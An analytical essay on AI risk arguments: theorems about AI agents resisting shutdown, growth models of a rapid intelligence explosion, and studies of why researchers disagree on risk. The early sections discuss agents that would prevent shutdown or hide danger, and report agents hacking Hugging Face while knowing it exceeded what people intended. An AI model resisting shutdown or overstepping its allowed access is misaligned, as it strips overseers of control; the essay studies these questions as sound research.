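Thorstad also examines two theorems. One, by Elliott Thornley, shows that under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down changes what the agent should expect. Suppose an agent that cares about people values carrying on at +10 if all is well, carrying on at −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and being switched off at zero. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, carrying on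 is worth about +9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40, and the agent will prefer to stop. An agent that cares only about its own project would learn the same thing from the request but carry on anyway. The theorem therefore supports the pessimist only with a further assumption about what the agent cares about.

The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that fits the training data. For every set that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct many others that don't. Thorstad replies that models don't learn like this. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training data included no albino snakes. This seems right about current models, which carry lessons over to new cases, if imperfectly.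 Thorstad's reply doesn't settle how well they would do so in situations very unlike their training data, which is what worries Hubinger and Yudkowsky.

Overestimating the problem can also do harm, because a solution can make agents perform worse. One proposed solution trains agents to be indifferent to how long they keep running, so they have no reason to resist shutdown. Given a choice between a short game with one coin and a long game with a hundred, such an agent picks at random and collects about fifty coins on average. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and thinks people should know how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept the loss.

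Thorstad's replies do more to expose missing premises than to show that those premises are false. Some recent behaviour also counts against relying on an agent's respect for people's wishes. Großmann recounts that OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026 recognised that the attack was outside what people intended. One reasoned that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Nobody had asked the agents to stop, and the result was far from an existential catastrophe, but they knew what people wanted and did something else. Thorstad's answer to Thornley also assumes that a person has already noticed the danger and made a request. An agent decides whether to hide the danger before any such request can give it a reason to reconsider.

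## Checking arguments for a rapid takeoff

People can act on a warning about an AI system only if they have time, and how much time depends on how quickly AI improves once it does its own research. The best-known argument that it would improve very quickly is Good's, from 1965.

### One task that intelligence always does better

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Good with coining "intelligence explosion". Ord points out that the argument leaves implicit the repetition in which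 one machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on.

The first half of the argument is true almost by definition, but "unquestionably" needs more support. Suppose machines could be scored for ability, and the first scores 100. It designs one that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175. The next scores 187.5, and each later gain is also half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 200. Good's conclusion requires that the gains don't shrink too fast and that each generation arrives soon after the last.

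Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on treating machine design as a single task that more intelligence always does better. Designing an AI model involves many tasks, such as thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments on scarce chips and waiting for training to finish, and intelligence speeds up some of these much more than others. Good's machine also only has to outdo any one person, while AI companies employ thousands. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that even if AI did all the research, an explosion might not follow, because ideas may get harder to find or the feedback may run into a bottleneck.

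Before looking for missing premises in the shutdown problem, Thorstad looked for them in the argument for a rapid takeoff. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on unsupported growth assumptions. Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, that computing has physical limits, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Thorstad also thinks that such a striking claim needs unusually strong evidence. Growth models help assess these objections by turning several of them into measurable quantities.

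### From one task to a growth model

Economists usually start with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes how research labour, L, raises software efficiency, A, which is the amount of useful work an AI model does with a given amount of computing power:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is how fast efficiency rises, and δ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises the pace by only about 52% (2^0.6), because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24% (2^−0.4).

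Once AI can do all the research, efficiency also determines how many researchers there are. A fixed stock of computing power, C, can run twice as many copies of a model that needs half as much of it, so L = CA. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves, because the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though machines do all the work.

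Papers on this topic use r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for the *returns to research effort*, which their fourth footnote defines as the quantity that governs how much an output changes when research inputs increase. They count only labour as an input because they hold computing power roughly constant. Their supplement sets r = λ/β. This r is 1.5 if doubling the total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

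Both versions of r pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Chan and colleagues' is 1.5. The two are nearly equal when β is close to 1, which makes it easy to miss that one has been confused with the other. Published estimates of "returns to research" are estimates of λ/β.

### The same numbers with and without a limit

Suppose that λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and efficiency is tripling every year at the moment AI takes over all the research. If g(0) is the growth rate at that moment, the growth rate t years later is

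g(t) = g(0) / (1 − 0.2 × ln 3 × t).

It reaches ten times its starting value after about 4.1 years, when efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. Less than six months later, the formula gives infinite efficiency.

Now suppose the project can't use more researchers than it had at the start, however many copies its computers could run. L stays constant, and efficiency after t years is (1 + 0.4 × ln 3 × t)^2.5 times its starting value. Over four years, efficiency rises only about 13-fold, and its growth rate falls by nearly two-thirds.

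| Years since AI took over | Efficiency if it simply keeps tripling | With no limit on parallel work | With usable labour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 217 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 81 | 38,000 | 13 |

The last two columns use the same λ and β, so an economist who knew both exactly still couldn't tell which column to expect. The difference comes entirely from the division premise, that more workers can divide the research among themselves. The standard model assumes this for any number of workers. The two columns are also fairly close after one year, so early figures from an AI company might not show which one applies.

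### How many researchers can work at once

A fixed limit is the extreme case, since AI would presumably also find better ways to organise research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers a limit that can rise. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a laboratory gains almost nothing if two teams write the same paper. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools raise the number of people who can usefully help. For example, a good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

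Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and distinguishes three cases:

1. If it improves at least as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result stands.
2. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

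As a rough illustration, suppose the amount of usable labour in the worked example grows as A^p, where p = 1 means no limit and p = 0 means a fixed limit. At p = 0.8, the growth rate takes about ten years to rise tenfold, rather than four. At p = 2/3, efficiency simply keeps tripling every year. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the real value of p.

The limit matters because the supply of AI researchers could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as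 much to run as today's.

Twenty million researchers would still have to wait for some things, such as training runs, in which each step depends on the one before. Soares worries about similar serial steps in alignment research. The researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records, so the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off jump. But copies of one model also share its biases, as Pfau pointed out about alignment research. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have.

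### Tasks that AI can't speed up

If AI can't speed up 10% of the work on a project that takes 100 days, the project still takes at least 10, so the whole speeds up at most tenfold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to scientific research. If AI makes a share f of the work S times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Speeding up 40% of the work by a factor of 90 makes the work as a whole only about 65% faster. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, Anthropic's research and development as a whole would speed up by about 35%. In practice, AI also helps with much of the rest.

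Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every task, but researchers can often do more of one task to get by with less of another. If people are slow at choosing which experiments to run, for example, AI could run many more small experiments, so that each choice matters less. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0 no task can make up for another, and higher values mean that they can do so more easily. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives how much research is possible if people must still do a share h of the tasks and AI labour for the rest is unlimited. For σ below 1, the most that L human researchers can achieve with this help is L × h^(−1/(1−σ)), which gives these limits:

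| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Maximum speedup if people must do 10% of tasks | If they must do 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.61 | about 370 times | about 130,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's baseline value for σ is 0.61, taken from another model of AI automation. This value raises the familiar limit of ten to nearly four hundred. Nobody has measured σ well for AI research, so Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks could be decisive, or it could matter little for decades.

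The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, people never hand over all of the work, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. AI must also become more efficient at the tasks it already does, because otherwise the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Both rates must exceed 1, and one can't make up for the other.

Tadepalli estimated the rate for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold, based partly on the trend in METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete. The rate for efficiency was only 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew their inputs from published ranges, but Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest improvement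 produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the need for computing power for experiments and training, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

### Experiments need chips

Another question about substitution is whether more thinking can replace more computing power. A careful researcher may learn as much from one small experiment as a careless one learns from ten. But the flaws in some ideas may appear only when they are tried at full scale, and in those cases extra researchers help little without extra computing power.

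Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing over that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards computing, labour and computing are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used 2.58% more computing per employee.

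Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of a company's largest models, instead of raw computing power. A company whose best model takes ten times as much computing to train also needs ten times as much for a comparable experiment, so the computing needed per experiment was rising. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers without extra experiments achieve nothing.

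The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, an explosion again depends on whether λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers would then produce an explosion by themselves. They don't choose between the two estimates. They had just 27 yearly observations, and had to assume that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing. If that ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

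Showing that computing power will eventually limit software progress doesn't refute a rapid takeoff unless the limit is low. According to the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, unlimited AI labour would make progress about 30 times as fast if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, were roughly 0.83. A year's progress would then take about twelve days. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, a σ of 0.5 allows only a doubling of speed.

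### Estimates of the returns to research

Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find depends on whether r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) then estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) excludes values below 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

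Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by the growth in spending on computing and in staff numbers at OpenAI, with computing weighted at two-thirds. On their figures, research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96.

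A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from better data, or from a few methods that help mainly in larger training runs. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without that growth in computing. Ho and Whitfill show that if research effort depends on computing in the same two-thirds proportion, holding computing fixed cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Other corrections would raise r, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and because a few much better researchers may achieve more than a great many average ones.

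Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the estimates without the cut for computing. Their averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. They assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears, AI progress reaches ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

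A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Jones's model doesn't allow λ above 1. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 37 months instead of 17. So in this model, r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does also depends on λ.

The evidence is too weak to show that an explosion will happen, so Thorstad's complaint about unsupported growth assumptions is fair against anyone who claims it will. Chan and colleagues claim only that an explosion could happen and that governments should prepare in case it does. These claims need much less support, and the estimates provide enough.

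### Is the loop strong enough yet?

These estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and eight other economists examine the feedback loop as it is now, in which more capable AI adds to research effort, research effort raises efficiency, and efficiency makes the next AI more capable. The strength of each link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before. If the product of the three strengths is above 1, AI progress speeds itself up even when the numbers of people and chips stay the same.

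Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their rough figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, after a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the engineers were very likely overestimating. But the 15% threshold assumes a return to research effort of 1. At 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the reported 9% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain from each point has been rising.

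Two of the nine described the work in a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They listed several things that could cut an acceleration short, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They concluded that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

AI can also speed up research on chips, and better chips help software research. Suppose that making software 1% better speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, and that making chips 1% better speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration by itself, because a 1% improvement speeds up research in the same field by less than 1%. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they can sustain an acceleration.

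*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general condition for explosive growth in a network of fields and adds the economic loop, in which growth pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. This is a good answer to the claim that any bottleneck must stop an explosion, but a weak one to doubts that automation will advance that fast. The network model also depends on the recombination premise, because an advance in one field has to be usable in the others.

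The feedback loops through chip technology and chip production are probably stronger than the software loop, but slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, chip technology alone about 65%, and chip production alone about 80%. But developers can use a better model almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

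### The time each round takes

The equations so far treat AI as improving continuously, but developers improve it in rounds, and even a brilliant design has no effect until somebody builds it. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. For example, if a system's ability starts at 1 and grows continuously at a yearly rate equal to its own square, the ability becomes infinite after one year. If the system instead adds the square of its ability once a year, its ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, which is extremely fast growth but still finite on every date.

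Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling in speed takes two years, and the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

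In practice, rounds almost certainly can't shrink to nothing. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the speed never becomes infinite, but after 3.75 years it is multiplying by 16 every year. A minimum round length therefore rules out the mathematical singularity but not a rapid takeoff. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up as machines take over from people, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

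Thorstad argues that physical limits will make improvement level off, and nobody in this debate denies it. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1. The argument for a rapid takeoff depends on how far away the limit is, since an intelligence explosion could still produce a thousandfold improvement before it stopped. Ord lists possible stopping points well short of perfect intelligence, such as the limits of silicon chips or a lack of training data for some skills.

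### What the models measure

In most of these models, efficiency grows, which makes AI researchers more numerous rather than more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

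A model of intelligence itself would need a scale to measure it. Thorstad argues that exponentially more computing power has often produced only steady improvements, as in chess. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Ord uses this example to show that "linear" and "exponential" can describe the same progress. This weakens Thorstad's objection and, equally, any optimistic argument that relies on a curve bending upwards on one particular scale.

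Some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, it has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, but another system might still do harder tasks, or do the same ones with far less computing power.

The checking premise hardly appears in the basic growth model, which assumes that every improvement AI researchers find is real and that everyone can tell. This is nearly true of work such as making code run faster, because a computer can time the result, but much less true of judging which research direction will matter in five years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities, such as software and mathematics, than in the broad ones that most of the economy depends on. They say it could spread if a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores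 discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where good data are scarce.

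## Asking where the assumptions come from and whether they drive risk estimates

The same growth model can predict an explosion or a plateau depending on numbers that nobody has measured well, and much of the evidence about alignment is just as inconclusive. Yet people arrive at firm and very different estimates of the risk, and the evidence they share can't explain all of the difference. Some of the difference may come from assumptions that researchers absorb from the people they train and work with. Outside observers have been looking for such assumptions in AI research since the 1960s.

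### Three early observers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers relied on four untested assumptions. The biological assumption was that the brain works in discrete steps, like a set of switches. The psychological assumption was that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information. The epistemological assumption was that people can write down all knowledge as formal rules, even if nobody consciously follows them. The ontological assumption was that the world consists of facts, each of which makes sense on its own.

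The ontological assumption is the division premise applied to everything. If it is true, programmers can give a computer common sense by entering one fact after another. Dreyfus thought they would never finish, because which facts matter depends on the situation. Readers of "the box was in the pen" know the pen is a child's playpen, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A programmer can add the sizes of boxes and pens, but the next sentence will require another fact, and the computer also has to pick out the relevant facts from millions.

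Dreyfus's predictions were less accurate than his diagnosis. In 1965 he pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called MacHack beat him. In the 1972 book he listed translation and riddles among the activities no kind of program could handle. Language models now do both, and they read "pen" correctly. In a 1992 edition he accepted that his objection to rules did not apply to neural networks, but he doubted they would generalise as people do without human bodies and needs. Language models have neither, and they can hold a sensible conversation about almost anything.

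Dreyfus was right that researchers wouldn't give computers common sense by writing out rules, but wrong to conclude that computers couldn't have it, because other researchers found a method that didn't need the assumptions he attacked. The optimists were also wrong, mostly about how long progress would take. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took forty years.

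Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, began fieldwork in American AI laboratories in 1986. She watched people build expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from a human specialist such as a doctor. The builders spoke of knowledge as a substance they had to extract from the expert's head, and they complained that the interviews were a bottleneck. Forsythe knew from her own interviewing that people often can't say how they do things, and that much of what an expert knows belongs to a group of colleagues. When a system failed on an unfamiliar case, the builders tended to look for more rules. She thought their idea of knowledge was part of the cause. Similarly, when she asked them about their own work, they described writing programs and left out the meetings and administration that filled much of the day.

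Philip Agre, who had trained at MIT's AI laboratory, described the same habit from the inside. In essays and a book published in 1997, he recalled that his colleagues used "planning" both for a precise technical procedure and for almost any purposeful behaviour, so they found it hard to imagine such behaviour without a plan. When planning programs proved too slow for a changing world, they saw a technical problem and tried to build faster planners. Agre and David Chapman instead wrote a program that played a video game by reacting to whatever mattered at the moment, such as a bee chasing it. Agre found that other researchers translated such proposals back into the language of planning, and so missed the point.

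The phrase "the alignment problem" could have a similar effect, since people who hear of a problem tend to ask when somebody will solve it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for another unnoticed substitution. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences, such as which of two answers a person likes better. But they built their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback. Such papers are likely to be about preferences, so the sample exaggerates how much the whole field relies on them.

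*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) uses Forsythe's work to interpret 75 interviews with technologists. It reports that AI ethics gained some legitimacy where it drew on the authority of automation and numbers, while practices based on lived experience did not. If so, a research culture can affect which objections its members take seriously, as well as which methods they choose.

### Who joins the field and who works together

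In an earlier study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examined four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a book about superintelligence in a campus group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and then write papers that the next student reads.

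Economists and surgeons, like people in AI safety, learn from others who share their outlook. Ahmed and colleagues' study is descriptive, and they chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

Some of the mechanisms are easy to document. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. *From Paperclips to Bombs*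 describes how moderators on LessWrong, the larger forum from which the Alignment Forum grew, read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears. It also reports that 64% of LessWrong members hold consequentialist views, meaning that they judge actions by their results.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately safety researchers work from researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship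 links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The separation is real, but less complete than the 83% figure suggests. About half of those authors had matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the most connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields, which they take as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration would exist in this network however the authors were divided into two fields. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with two other specialities, such as computer vision and translation, which may be just as separate. Co-authorship is also only indirect evidence of what researchers believe.

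### Two views of what AI is

Field (2025) surveyed beliefs about AI directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and receiving 111 responses. The answers fell into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

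Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The survey also covered *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with this idea had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The paper's abstract overstates respondents' ignorance by reporting that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

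The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, took a more intensive approach. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and paid close attention to why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. For eight weeks in 2023 they read, argued and made forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives these median forecasts:

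| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

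The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI is coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute found broader differences behind these. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several steps.

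Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in similar projects said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

A third study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, fill in unstated premises, and find where optimists and pessimists contradict each other. On existential risk, claims about causes made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the underlying disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the disagreements. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements, and values also made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises.

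Koçak and colleagues' main example, a disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, is closely related to solvability. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, Yampolskiy uses premises about self-modifying software and the lack of second chances to conclude that control is impossible. A belief about solvability can therefore result from someone's reasoning about risk, and researchers who find it alongside a high risk estimate shouldn't assume that the belief came first.

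### Asking whether alignment is solvable

Surveys in 2026 have covered related topics without isolating this question. In February, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey covered risk, timing and how to spend money, but not whether alignment has a solution. In essays written for the event, attendees disagreed about whether automated alignment research is a real strategy or merely a hope.

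Two people can give the same risk estimate while disagreeing about whether alignment can be solved. Suppose both put the risk at 25%. One is sure that alignment is solvable but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that companies will rush. The other trusts the companies but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that no solution exists. Regulation would reassure the first person but do little to reassure the second.

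*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, an undated report by AE Studio, found that alignment researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. That is a judgement about the field's progress, not about whether alignment can be solved. A useful survey would ask separately whether a solution exists, whether people could recognise it, and whether they will find it in time. It would also have to define what counts as a solution.

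### What would show that an assumption causes an estimate

A belief that often accompanies a high estimate of risk may cause that estimate. It may also be an effect, if people who are already worried look for reasons. Or something else may produce both, as when a student joins a community that teaches the belief and the worry together. Field's survey has a simpler problem. One of the opinions that define the tool view is "catastrophic risks are overstated", so it is partly circular to say that people think the risk is low because they hold the tool view.

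The Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants because of their risk estimates, so any other difference between superforecasters and experts in the effective altruism network will look like an explanation of those estimates. A preference for arguments with many steps may also be a result of people's views on risk rather than a cause. One commenter suggested that concerned people rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic can just point out that nothing like it has happened before.

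The most direct test would be an experiment in which researchers randomly give some people good evidence for or against one premise, for example that reviewers can reliably check alignment research. They would then check whether people's belief in that premise changed and whether their risk estimates changed with it. Following students from before they join the field would also help, by showing whether the assumption or the worry comes first.

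Field ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable. The passages also argued for many things at once, so even a strong effect would not have shown which premise was responsible.

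A cheaper method is to ask people for conditional estimates. For any forecaster,

risk = P(solved) × P(catastrophe if solved) + P(not solved) × P(catastrophe if not solved).

A worried forecaster might give alignment a 40% chance of being solved in time, and put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it is and 30% if it isn't, for a total risk of 20%. Raising the chance of solving alignment to 90%, with the other numbers unchanged, lowers the total to 7.5%. That is a large drop, but 7.5% is still about sixty times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. So this forecaster and a sceptic must also disagree about what happens if alignment fails.

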